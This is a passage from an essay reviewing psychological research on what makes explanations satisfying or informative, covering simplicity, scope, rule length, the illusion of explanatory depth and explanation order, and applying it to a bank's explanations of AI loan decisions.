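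Mara has no such opportunity, because she sees only one decision. A false explanation can fit everything she sees until she has banked there for ten years and the bank refuses her again. Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting people explore contrasting cases, which would help her if the answers came from the bank's real system. She could re-enter her application with ten years as a customer, see that the decision stayed the same, and then try a different postcode. If a language model instead generated the answers from its own explanation, she would read that ten years would have been enough.

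## Whether short explanations help more than full ones

Even if every answer comes from the bank's real system, the bank still has to decide how much to tell Mara. It could say only that her debts were too high, or also mention her short history as a customer, her lack of a guarantor and the spring when she lost work. Programmers have mostly assumed that shorter is better. Lakkaraju and colleagues, for instance, designed their method to reward having few rules and conditions. Some psychological experiments support this assumption, because people often favour the explanation with the fewest causes, but in other experiments people favoured the explanation with more causes.

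Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Some asked people which explanation was most satisfying, others asked which was most likely to be true, and a few timed people and counted their mistakes as they used an explanation. These measures can easily give different results. For example, Mara might enjoy a full account of why the bank refused her a loan, doubt half of it, and be unable to work out from it whether the bank will lend to her sister.

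### One disease or two

Suppose Cheryl is nauseous, has gained weight and is always tired. She might be pregnant, or she might have caught a stomach virus, stopped exercising and developed glandular fever. In early experiments, people strongly preferred the pregnancy explanation, although they tended to choose the virus if nausea was her only symptom. Lombrozo points out that people may have preferred pregnancy simply because it was more probable, since three unrelated causes rarely occur together.

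*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) sought to separate people's preference for simple explanations from the effect of probability. Participants diagnosed an alien called Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. So Treda has either Tritchet's syndrome or both of the other diseases.

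Which explanation is likelier depends on how common the diseases are. Suppose that 150 of the planet's 750 aliens have Morad's disease, 150 have a Humel infection, and neither disease affects the chance of catching the other. Then a fifth of the aliens with Morad's disease also have the infection, so 30 aliens have both. If we ignore aliens with all three diseases, the odds are:

| Aliens with Tritchet's syndrome | Aliens with both other diseases | Chance that Treda has Tritchet's syndrome |
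|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | 83% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 9% |

Lombrozo told people how common each disease was and asked for the most satisfying explanation. When the two explanations were equally likely, most people chose the single disease. A majority chose two diseases only when that explanation was ten times as likely. At those odds, choosing the single disease is wrong ten times out of eleven. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) describe the same experiments in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* but put the threshold at four times, which is still well above the point where two diseases become more likely than one.

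When Lombrozo told people which explanation was more likely, they chose it even if it involved two diseases. So people seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they have to work out the probabilities themselves. Relying on simplicity can also distort their memory. People who chose the single disease when it was unlikely tended to recall it as more common than it had been, especially if they chose an explanation before recalling the figures.

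Young children show a similar preference. Bonawitz and Lombrozo, in *Occam's Rattle*, used a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter pretended to knock over a bag of chips, both parts of the toy came on, and she asked what had fallen in. In one condition, the bag held 1 blue chip, 18 red and 18 green. If one chip or two were equally likely to fall, the probabilities were:

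- Red and green together: ½ × 2 × (18/37) × (18/36) ≈ 0.243
- Blue, alone or with another chip: ½ × (1/37) + ½ × (2/37) ≈ 0.041

The pair was therefore six times as likely. Other groups saw bags with different odds. Each group had 16 children, aged about four to six, or 16 adults, and they answered as follows:

| Likelihood of the pair compared with blue | Children: blue | Children: red and green | Children: other | Adults: blue | Adults: red and green |
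|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Twice | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Four times | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Six times | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

The children took the odds into account but favoured the single chip. Seven children in the first row gave other answers, such as a blue chip and a red one, which makes that result less clear. A child who wanted as few causes as possible would have left out the red chip. In a second experiment, a mechanical claw picked the chips, and every bag held the same total number. When the odds were equal, 10 children chose the single chip and 5 chose the pair.

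The adults showed no preference for the single chip. Lombrozo suggests that this was because the numbers and the mechanism were easier to grasp than in the alien task. The question was also different, since the adults were asked what fell into the toy rather than which explanation was satisfying. But the different question can't be the only reason, because Johnson and colleagues later asked people for the most likely explanation and they still favoured a single cause.

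### Causes that are themselves unexplained

The simplicity of an explanation may depend on how many causes it leaves unexplained, rather than how many it includes. Suppose a patient is tired and losing weight. One doctor blames insomnia and a poor appetite. Another agrees but adds that depression caused both. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but only the depression is left unexplained, whereas the first explains neither the insomnia nor the poor appetite.

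Pacer and Lombrozo compared two measures of an explanation's simplicity in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017): the number of unexplained causes and the total number of causes. They showed people many sample diagnoses, from which people could learn how often the causes occurred together, and then asked them to explain a new case. People chose the explanation with fewer unexplained causes more often than the probabilities justified, but showed no sign of preferring fewer causes in total.

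An explanation can become simpler as it gets longer. If the bank says it refused Mara because of her debts and a missed phone bill, she has to accept two unrelated facts. If it adds that losing work led to both, the explanation includes one more cause, but the other two now follow from it.

People may also prefer simple explanations partly because they like efficiency, which has little to do with explaining. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports seven experiments by Ori Friedman and colleagues, with 2,820 participants. People learned about a simple and a complex way to produce an outcome, then judged which was more appealing, either as an explanation of why the outcome had happened or as a way to bring it about. Their preferences were similar in both cases. Efficiency is a good reason to choose a method, but it doesn't show that anyone used it.

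### Symptoms that nobody checked

The number of effects an explanation covers, which psychologists call its scope, can matter more than the number of causes. Suppose Treda has sore minttels but nobody has checked for purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, and Morad's disease always causes only the soreness. If the diseases are equally common, Treda is equally likely to have either one, since both cause the soreness. But Khemlani and colleagues found in 2011 that people prefer the narrower explanation in cases like this. They seem to treat an unchecked symptom as evidence against the disease that would cause it.

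Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, compared the effects of an explanation's scope and its simplicity, measured by the number of diseases. They asked 221 Japanese students to imagine they were doctors and estimate the probability that each patient had a certain disease or pair of diseases. In some cases, the doctor lacked the equipment to check for one of the symptoms. Scope had a large effect on estimates in all three versions of the experiment, while simplicity had no detectable effect in any.

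This is compatible with Lombrozo's results, because the students knew how common each pair of diseases was and didn't need to guess it from the number of diseases. They also judged one explanation at a time instead of choosing between two. In a second experiment, Shimojo and colleagues taught students about the structure of explanations, and the number of causes then affected the students' estimates too.

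An explainer who wants to be believed may therefore do better to avoid implying things the listener can't check. If the bank tells Mara only that her debts are half her income, she has less to doubt than if it tells her she is "in financial difficulty", which she may question because she has never missed her rent.

### Everyday explanations with several causes

Outside the laboratory, people often prefer explanations that give more causes. In 2017, psychologists had 235 people each rate one of 24 explanations from an internet forum where people ask for simple answers to difficult questions about history, law, public health and social policy. The explanations that people considered more complex also tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.49).

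The psychologists then drew a causal diagram of each explanation. People rated explanations higher when they had more separate starting causes (0.64), but the average number of steps from those causes to the outcome made no difference (0.08). Longer texts also got higher ratings, but this link largely disappeared once the psychologists accounted for how well written people thought the explanations were.

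A knowledgeable writer may both list more causes and write more clearly, so these correlations can't show that the extra causes made the explanations better. The team therefore ran an experiment with 90 people. One question was why China's population was still growing despite its one-child policy. One group read that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. Another read that people were living longer and that wealthy couples could afford the fines. A third read both answers combined.

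For all six questions, people rated the joined version higher than the average of its two parts. Overall, 75 of the 90 people rated the joined versions higher. They did so even when an explanation had more causes than they had earlier said a good answer should include.

But joining two explanations can't make them more likely to be true. Readers seem to have taken the causes for granted. One explanation of China's growth relied on a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly. So this experiment is good evidence about which explanations people like, but not about which they would believe if they had reason to doubt them.

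The causes also combined differently from Treda's diseases. If Treda has Tritchet's syndrome, we don't need the other two diseases to explain her symptoms, so choosing them means assuming she has both by coincidence. Longer lives and rural exemptions can both add to a population, so one doesn't make the other unnecessary. A later experiment with 544 adults fits this distinction. Participants strongly preferred one cause when the alternative was two causes that each explained a different effect, but they preferred two causes when either was enough to produce the same single effect.

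### Few causes as a sign of probability, many as a sign of fit

Johnson and colleagues try to explain both preferences with a single theory. It starts from Bayes' theorem, which says how to compare two explanations, A and B, in the light of some evidence:

P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

The first ratio on the right compares how likely the explanations were before we had the evidence, and the second compares how well they fit it.

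Suppose a plane has crashed, and that its landing system, wings and engine each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that both the wings and the engine failed is then 1 in 1,000,000. If either explanation would make a crash certain, a landing system failure is 1,000 times as likely as the double failure. Now suppose that black smoke also came from the engine before the crash. If a landing system failure had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing both the smoke and the crash, while the double failure was sure to produce them, the odds of a landing system failure against the double failure become 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10, so the explanation with two causes is now ten times as likely.

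People rarely know such figures, so Johnson and colleagues propose that people estimate both ratios from the number of causes in an explanation. People would take few causes as a sign that the explanation was likely to begin with, and many causes as a sign that it fits the evidence well.

They tested this with 71 people and some invented diseases of elves. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one particular disease or two others. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases), their answers averaged −2.19, so they thought the one disease was more likely. Another group judged whether an elf with the one disease or an elf with the two others was more likely to develop a certain pair of symptoms. Their answers averaged 1.41, so they thought the two diseases fitted the symptoms better.

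Nothing they had read supported that second judgement. If a disease produces each of its symptoms independently 80 per cent of the time, either elf has a 64 per cent chance of developing both (0.8 × 0.8). Johnson and two colleagues had found a similar error in 2014, when people drew curves through points on a graph. They thought more complicated curves passed closer to the points even when they didn't.

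The theory also predicts that people will favour a single cause less strongly when causes are unreliable. If a disease always produces its symptoms, explanations with one cause or several fit perfectly, and only the preference for fewer causes remains. If it produces them only sometimes, people have to guess how well each explanation fits, and that guess should favour explanations with more causes.

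In an experiment with 66 people, the average preference for a single disease over a pair was −3.81 when the diseases always caused their symptoms and between −3.00 and −2.48 when they didn't (scores closer to zero mean a weaker preference). To keep the true odds equal, Johnson and colleagues gave the single disease a lower percentage, for example 80 per cent against 90 per cent for each of the pair (0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.8). The preference might therefore have been weaker only because people were drawn to the larger number. Johnson and colleagues reply that it should then have kept weakening as they widened the gap between the percentages. It weakened from −3.00 to −2.50 when the gap first widened, but not when it widened again, so their reply is reasonable but not decisive.

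The other prediction is that people should prefer a single cause more strongly for physical events than for social ones, because they expect physical events to have fewer causes. This held when 390 people explained, for example, odd patterns in ultraviolet waves or a volleyball team's good teamwork. With reliable causes, the averages were −2.76 for physical events and −1.81 for social ones.

This helps reconcile the evidence. Treda's diseases always produced their symptoms, so only how common the diseases were should have mattered. People who rated the forum explanations assumed the causes were real, so they could focus on whether those causes accounted for the outcome. Most of the forum topics were also social. But participants in Johnson and colleagues' study still favoured one cause on average (−1.22), even for social cases where causes didn't always produce their effects. The theory predicts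 that the preference for one cause will weaken, but not when it will reverse. Whether the causes compete or add up is probably at least as important.

### Do longer rules seem more plausible?

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, draw a similar distinction between a comprehensible model, which people can apply to new cases with few mistakes, and a plausible one, which they are likely to accept. A program that refuses every loan is comprehensible, but few customers would accept its rule as a reason for being refused.

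A short rule can identify something without describing it well. The rule "if an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant" needs no other condition, but someone who had never seen an elephant would learn more from a rule that also mentioned tusks, big ears and thick grey skin. This may be why medical experts in a 1993 study rejected the rules in a decision tree as too short.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people generally find short rules more plausible by showing them pairs of computer-generated rules about mushrooms, traffic deaths, films and the quality of life in cities. One rule in each pair was longer, but both applied to a similar number of cases and were about equally accurate. In one pair, the shorter rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the longer one required broad gills, a smooth stalk, a single ring and a brown spore print.

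Of the nearly 3,000 judgements in the five experiments, only 1,002 came from the basic test of length. In that test, Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for cities, 0.05 for traffic and −0.01 for films. People therefore preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, but had no clear preference in the other two subjects. The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs of rules, so a few odd pairs, perhaps ones that mentioned a smell, could have influenced it a lot.

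Some people may also have misread the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most guests will be one or the other, not both. Anyone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition adds cases, when it actually excludes some. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with people who had passed a quiz that included questions about "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. Far more people failed this quiz than the earlier one, so the misreading seems common.

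Knowledge of the subject may also matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was employment, which they knew something about, but preferred smaller models when it was contact lenses. If this pattern is general, a loan officer may want the bank's full set of rules, while a first-time borrower may want only a few.

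### Time and mistakes

People who find a long rule convincing may still struggle to use it. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how well people use such rules, with a decision set that described an invented alien's tastes in food or its medical treatment. People saw the alien's situation, the rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers recruited 600 people but excluded those who failed the practice questions.

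They estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

| What the researchers added | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 |

At these rates, someone needs about half a minute longer to check a set of ten lines than a set of two. People also liked the longer sets less.

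Accuracy changed much less. In the medical version, people made slightly more mistakes with more lines and slightly fewer with more new concepts, perhaps because the concepts made them concentrate. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so difficult rules would mostly have slowed them down.

Some of the rule sets that Narayanan and colleagues tested defined a new concept on a separate line, for example that it counts as "windy" if the alien is coughing or checking the news. Others repeated "coughing or checking the news" wherever it was needed. To the researchers' surprise, people answered 12 to 15 seconds faster without the separate definition, although the lines were longer. With a definition, the reader has to find one line, remember it and apply it to another. The bank might therefore do better to write "a customer for ten years" in its rule than to define an "established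 customer" elsewhere, at least if it uses the phrase only once or twice.

Lage and colleagues extended this work to other tasks and again found that new concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did, by about six seconds compared with one. The task had a larger effect than either. People took 14 to 20 seconds longer to judge whether a change would alter the system's response than to work out the response itself, and they made more mistakes. A set of rules that is short enough for one task may therefore be too demanding for another.

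In both studies, the rules on the screen always contained everything people needed, so a shorter set left out nothing relevant. But shortening a real explanation usually means removing information. Blom and colleagues' participants missed the general rules when a program left them out. Lage and colleagues describe a small study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked.

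An extra line can be worth the time it takes. At the rates Narayanan and colleagues found, a line about guarantors would take Mara's sister three or four seconds. Without it, she would expect a refusal, although the bank's system approved loans for six of the eight people like her.

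## Whether people learn more from the explanations they prefer

The bank could decide whether to mention guarantors by showing customers two versions of its explanation and asking which they prefer. Many researchers similarly test explanations of AI systems by asking users to rate how helpful or satisfying the explanations are. Testing understanding takes more work, because someone has to write questions with right answers and customers have to answer them. This test would be unnecessary if people reliably learned more from the explanations they liked.

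Ratings could mislead the bank in two ways. People may misjudge how much they understand, and so think they learned a lot from an explanation that taught them little. Or they may be wrong about what kind of explanation teaches well, and ask for one that helps them no more than another would.

### Explaining a zip

The illusion of explanatory depth is the best-known example of such misjudgement. Rozenblit and Keil, who measured it in 2002, first taught people to use a seven-point scale. Participants saw examples of how someone with a shallow, middling or deep understanding would explain a crossbow, which stood for ratings of 1, 4 and 7. Then they rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The rest of the procedure dealt with only four of these:

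| What people did | How they then rated their understanding |
|---|---|
| Rated the item before explaining anything | Towards the high end of the scale |
| Wrote a step-by-step explanation of how it works | Much lower |
| Answered a question that depends on the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylindrical lock | Lower still |
| Read an expert's explanation | Shallow at the start, but much deeper now |

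Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, cite an estimate of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49) for the illusion, which is a moderate effect. Many people's ratings barely change, while others find that they have almost nothing to write.

The last stage is the most like receiving an explanation, but it is the least informative. People felt they understood the device much better after reading the expert's account, and they probably did. However, nobody then took the account away and asked them to explain the device again. They may have been as overconfident about what they had just read as they had been about zips.

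According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them, as in an online video. They assume that because they understand what they can observe of a phenomenon, they also understand the mechanism behind it.

### Where the illusion appears, and why

Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows, as well as for devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people. Other psychologists have found it for political policies, historical and economic issues, and mental disorders.

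Studies disagree about some of the exceptions to the illusion. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes the illusion as absent for procedures and as much weaker, but still present, for facts and narratives. Rozenblit and Keil found little sign of it for film plots, but a later thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports that people do overestimate how well they know the plots of familiar films. Like the earlier work, the thesis found no illusion for common procedures.

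Perhaps procedures are different because people test their knowledge of a procedure whenever they use it. Someone who has forgotten how to cook pasta finds out when she next tries to make it, but she can use a zip all her life without having to explain how its teeth lock. If so, Mara can probably judge well whether she knows how to apply for a loan, but not whether she knows how the bank decides.

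Psychologists have proposed several causes of the illusion. One is that people confuse a device's function with its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English encourages this confusion. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. So people asked how well they know how a speaker works may answer the easier question of whether they can use one. Another possible cause is that people notice a device's visible parts and forget about the hidden ones.

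Another proposal is that people fail to distinguish what they know from what others know. In experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, people read about made-up phenomena. They rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the information was easy to get. Since the phenomena didn't exist, the higher ratings can't have come from anything people knew about them.

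The evidence is mixed on a third proposal, that people overestimate their knowledge of a subject more when understanding it is socially desirable. People overestimate their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, and they also consider it more socially desirable to understand inflation. Gaviria and Corredor had found such a link in earlier studies. But when they tested 255 students on events in their country's history, desirability had no direct effect on how much the students overestimated their knowledge.

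### What a falling rating measures

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested the usual account of these experiments, which is that people lower their ratings because trying to explain a zip makes them notice particular gaps in what they know about zips. In one experiment, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. They lowered their ratings of the other five devices as well as the one they had explained. In later experiments, people who had tried to explain how a zip works said they knew less about how snow forms.

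Nobody's knowledge of snow had changed in the meantime, so a rating of understanding seems to reflect how competent a person feels in general, as well as what she knows about the subject. The bank's customers would probably give the same loan explanations worse ratings if they were first asked to explain their pensions.

Julianne Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, had people explain six of twelve devices. Their ratings of their own understanding fell further for the devices they hadn't explained than for those they had. In a second experiment, part of this drop lasted a week and extended to devices that were new to the participants. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to be more modest about their knowledge, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret.

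Some of the fall may have nothing to do with explaining, because people's first ratings on many scales tend to be higher than their later ones, even if nothing happens in between. Another suggestion is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when someone measures them again. This is less likely because it would raise unusually low ratings as well as reduce unusually high ones, so it can't easily account for a fall in the average. Two of the experiments by Meyers and colleagues included a comparison group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. This group's ratings also fell, but by less, as Wilson notes. So explaining does have an effect of its own, and experiments without such a group exaggerate it.

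Ratings do contain some information. In one set of experiments, psychologists asked people to rate their knowledge of bicycles from 1 to 7 and then to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch. Most of the people in the first two groups seldom or never cycled:

| Group | Average first rating | People with at least one serious drawing error | Correlation between first rating and errors |
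|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 4.6 | 44% | −0.43 |
| 94 non-experts, told what the test was about | 4.2 | 60% | −0.36 |
| 68 keen cyclists | 5.4 | 9% | −0.35 |

A common error was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Errors were almost as frequent when people only had to pick the right picture, so poor drawing wasn't the main problem. People who rated themselves higher made fewer errors, but the correlation was −0.43, so the ratings accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in errors. Serious errors were almost five times as common in the first group as among the keen cyclists, yet the first group's average rating was less than a point lower.

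If the bank's customers are similar, a survey would identify confused customers better than guesswork would, but it would still miss many who don't know they are confused.

### Function before mechanism

Even people who know exactly how little they understand might choose the wrong explanation to learn from. Adults have firm views, for example, about the order in which to explain things. McCarthy and Keil (2022), in *A Right Way to Explain*, asked 160 Americans whether a teacher should first tell her students what a machine, or a part of a body or plant, is for or how it works. The participants clearly preferred to start with what it is for.

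This could simply mean that people like hearing about functions, so the next study used an explanation that contained both the function and the mechanism. Each of 320 people saw the information in only one order and rated that order from 1 (so bad that students couldn't learn anything) to 100 (perfect). Those who saw the function first gave ratings about 18 points higher than those who saw the mechanism first.

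The preference for hearing about function before mechanism may be part of a broader preference for hearing about the whole before its parts. To say what an engine is for, we have to mention the car, and to say how it works, we have to mention pistons and spark plugs. Someone who puts function first is therefore usually putting the whole first too. In two more studies, each with 80 people, participants wanted to hear about the whole before a part, and about a part before its own subparts, even without any mention of functions or mechanisms.

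McCarthy and Keil then made the two preferences conflict. People had no clear preference between starting with how the whole thing works and starting with what one part is for. But they preferred starting with how the whole thing works to starting with what a part of a part is for. So people seem to care at least as much about starting with the big picture as about starting with a purpose.

In a 1972 experiment, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson gave people ambiguous passages to read. People understood and remembered the passages much better if they had first seen a title or picture that made the topic clear.

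But the preferred order did not help people learn about machines and body parts. *Adults' learning of complex explanations violates their intuitions about optimal explanatory order* (*Cognition*, 2024) first confirmed both preferences, then tested how well people learned the names of parts, their functions and the mechanism from lessons that presented the same material in different orders. People whose lessons followed the preferred order learned no more than people whose lessons broke one or both of the rules. Order still made no difference when the researchers repeated the test without diagrams, which might have made up for a bad order. People learned something from all the lessons, and their scores were neither too high nor too low to show a benefit.

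McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024), in *Strong but wrong*, report a similar experiment with 96 adults, who learned about things such as a laser welder or a fish's swim bladder. There were three multiple-choice questions about function and three about mechanism, and someone who guessed would get 0.75 right in each set. The average scores were:

| Group | Function questions (out of 3) | Mechanism questions (out of 3) |
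|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Lesson in either order | 2.83 | 2.16 |

The order had almost no effect on the function questions. On the mechanism questions, people who read about the mechanism first got about 0.4 more right, on average, than people who read about the function first. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but it is the opposite of what people expect.

With only about 32 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a slight advantage for the usual order. Scores on the function questions were also so close to the maximum that a better order could hardly have raised them. The *Cognition* paper avoids the second problem, and its null result is more convincing. Neither experiment shows that order never matters, because both used short lessons about a single object and identified it with a picture or a name. Bransford and Johnson's readers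 did badly because they had no such help.

In a survey of 60 adults, McCarthy and colleagues found that most considered mechanisms harder to learn than functions, and the scores in the table support this view. Perhaps people know this because they have often struggled to learn how something works. But they rarely get the same lesson in two different orders, so they have had little chance to find out that their views about order are mistaken.

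### Lessons that adults consider too hard

People often choose explanations for others. Parents and teachers, for example, choose them for children, and they may choose badly if they misjudge what children can learn.

Chuey, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *No guts, no glory*, asked 41 adults at what age most children would understand videos on 22 topics. The adults gave the highest average age, 12.3 years, to a video about how a car engine works, ranking it above videos about the industrial revolution and how a computer works, and above an episode of *Game of Thrones*.

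The researchers then tested 240 children aged six to nine. Some watched a seven-minute video about the internal combustion engine that its makers had designed for college-level adults. It showed more than a hundred separate parts. The children answered questions about the names and movements of the parts, either straight afterwards or a week later. They also had to tell a real engine expert from an impostor by what each of them said. For instance, one character said that when one part of the engine goes faster, all the other parts have to go faster too. The other said that when some parts go faster, others have to slow down. The video implied the answer but never stated it. The average numbers of correct answers were:

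| Task | No video | Straight after the video | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of parts | 1.92 | 4.37 | 4.02 |
| Movement of parts | 1.95 | 3.12 | 2.77 |
| Picking the real expert | 2.67 | 4.07 | 3.50 |

Children retained much more after a week than the researchers had expected. But on the third task, most of the benefit went to the eight- and nine-year-olds, while the younger children scored close to chance with or without the video. The results also depended on the idea. Both age groups understood that the parts move in step, but only the older children still knew it a week later. Only the older children understood that no single part controls the rest, and they seem to have forgotten it within a week. There was no good evidence that either group learned that the engine has to hold the fuel in for a moment.

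The adults were not necessarily wrong about when most children would "understand" the video, because a child who can name the parts and spot an impostor may still be unable to say why the car moves. But an eight-year-old would learn quite a lot from the video, so the adults' estimate would be a bad reason to withhold it.

Adults do seem inclined to leave mechanisms out of children's lessons. In *Adult Intuitions about Mechanistic Content in Elementary School Science Lessons*, Betz, McCarthy and Keil (2021) had 180 adults choose one of three things to drop from each of eight lessons because the teacher was short of time. On average, they dropped the mechanism 3.4 times, the names of parts 2.4 times and the functions 2.1 times. The difference came from the lessons about living things, since people who considered machines dropped all three about equally often. In another of the paper's studies,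 adults thought that mechanisms were the hardest of the three to learn. They didn't think this gap narrowed between the ages of about six and eleven, although Chuey and colleagues found large differences between children only two years apart.

Betz and colleagues found that 180 schoolteachers had much the same expectations as other adults about the content of science lessons. Both groups thought a teacher was less likely to cover mechanisms than names or functions. That expectation may simply be accurate for the schools they know.

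Children may also get more out of a partial explanation than adults expect. In *Children's unexpected inferences across knowledge types* (2024), McCarthy, Courtney and Keil taught some children aged six to nine only what a thing was for, and others only how it worked. Both groups could then work out some of what they hadn't been taught. Adults in the paper expected people who know a thing's mechanism to know its function too, but not the reverse. This makes it less worrying when a teacher has to leave something out. However, a child who can answer a few questions about power steering after hearing what it is for has not learned the mechanism as well as a full lesson could teach it.

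### Satisfaction and prediction among users of AI systems

Users of AI systems are prone to the same illusion. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found it among people trying to understand a system that predicts loan defaults, which is close to Mara's situation. People may judge their own understanding better if they have to predict the system's decisions, particularly if they then find out whether they were right. The bank could therefore use a few practice cases to measure its customers' understanding and correct their overconfidence.

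Technical training does not fully protect people from accepting a model too readily. Kaur and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists tools that displayed explanations of a model built from data on adults' incomes. The tools were meant to help them examine the model critically, but seemed to encourage them to decide quickly that it was adequate, based on a superficially plausible story about its results.

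When a machine makes a decision, trying to explain it seems to have less effect on how well people think they understand it. Cadario and colleagues (2021) asked people to explain how either a doctor or an AI system judges whether a skin blemish might be cancerous. People who tried to explain the doctor's reasoning realised that they understood it less well than they had thought. Those who tried to explain the AI system's reasoning lowered their ratings of their own understanding by less. Illusions about machines may be harder to correct. But if people claimed less understanding of the system to begin with, their ratings had less room to fall, and they were less deceived about the system than about the doctor.

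Warren and colleagues (2023) and Celar and Byrne (2023) directly compared people's ratings of explanations with their understanding. Participants used an AI system that predicts whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. Some received causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he had drunk many units of alcohol. Others received matching counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer.

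People who received counterfactual explanations were more satisfied with them and trusted the system more than people who received causal ones. But Warren and colleagues found that both kinds of explanation improved people's predictions of the system's decisions equally. A designer who relied on the ratings would have been wrong, on this measure, to conclude that people learned more from counterfactuals.

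People might also want explanations for purposes other than forward simulation. Celar and Byrne found that counterfactuals were better at bringing people's own decisions about whether to drive into line with the system's recommendations. Perhaps people liked counterfactuals because they point to something a person can do, which is to drink less. If so, the ratings reflected a real advantage that the prediction test didn't measure. But following a system's advice helps only when the advice is good. If the system wrongly predicts that a driver is under the limit, she would be safer with an explanation she found less convincing.

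Explanations from language models may make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from 2026, argues that people tend to believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and that this illusion will grow as access becomes effortless. People may also mistake a shallow explanation from an AI system for a deep one. The essay offers this as a prediction, not an experimental result, but it fits what Sloman and Rabb found with their made-up phenomena. Researchers could easily adapt Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to test it. People would read a language model's explanation, rate their understanding, close the window, write the explanation out themselves and rate their understanding again.

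### What satisfaction may lead to

People who defend ratings can accept all this and still argue that satisfaction matters because an enjoyable explanation may hold people's attention and lead them to ask more questions. They could then learn more in the end, even if they learn no more from the explanation itself. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared the satisfaction of an explanation to an orgasm, since each is a pleasure that rewards people for doing something useful. Lombrozo and Liquin similarly argue that people's selectiveness about explanations makes them effective learners. People are more curious about a "why" question when they expect the answer to teach them something useful, though Lombrozo and Liquin acknowledge that these expectations are imperfect.

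People sometimes learn more from the explanations that satisfy them. *Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning* describes earlier research in which preschool children seemed less satisfied when an adult repeated their question back to them than when the adult gave a real explanation. The children also remembered causal explanations better. But it is easy to tell an explanation from a reply that explains nothing. The adults in McCarthy and Keil's studies and the users of the drink-drive system were comparing explanations that were all fairly good, and their preferences did not reliably predict what they would learn.

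Learning experiments may also underestimate the value of satisfaction. Participants are usually paid to read to the end and answer questions, even if they find the material dull, but the bank's customers can throw its letter away. If half of them stop reading the less satisfying version after two lines, customers will learn less from it on average, even if those who finish it learn just as much as they would from the other version.

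This defense of ratings works only if preferred explanations make people more willing to continue. The *Cognition* paper on the order of explanations studied this kind of effect and found that order made only a modest difference to experiences such as curiosity and frustration. That gives the defense some support, but not much, given how strongly people had preferred one order. It would be more informative to let people stop reading whenever they liked, or ask whatever they wanted to know next, and then test them.

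Satisfaction with an explanation can also lead people to stop asking questions too soon, because they think they already understand. Losing some of that confidence may make them more willing to learn. In earlier work, Meyers and colleagues asked people to explain economic issues, such as how trade with China affects the American economy, and then told them what either professional economists or members of the public thought. After failing to explain the issue, people changed their opinions more in response to the economists than to the public. The same happened when they had instead failed to explain something unrelated to economics, how a helicopter takes off.

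Mara might be content with a letter that says her debts were too high, and put it away. If the letter had left her slightly puzzled about why her neighbour got his loan, she might have called the bank and learned about the exception for people who had been customers for ten years.

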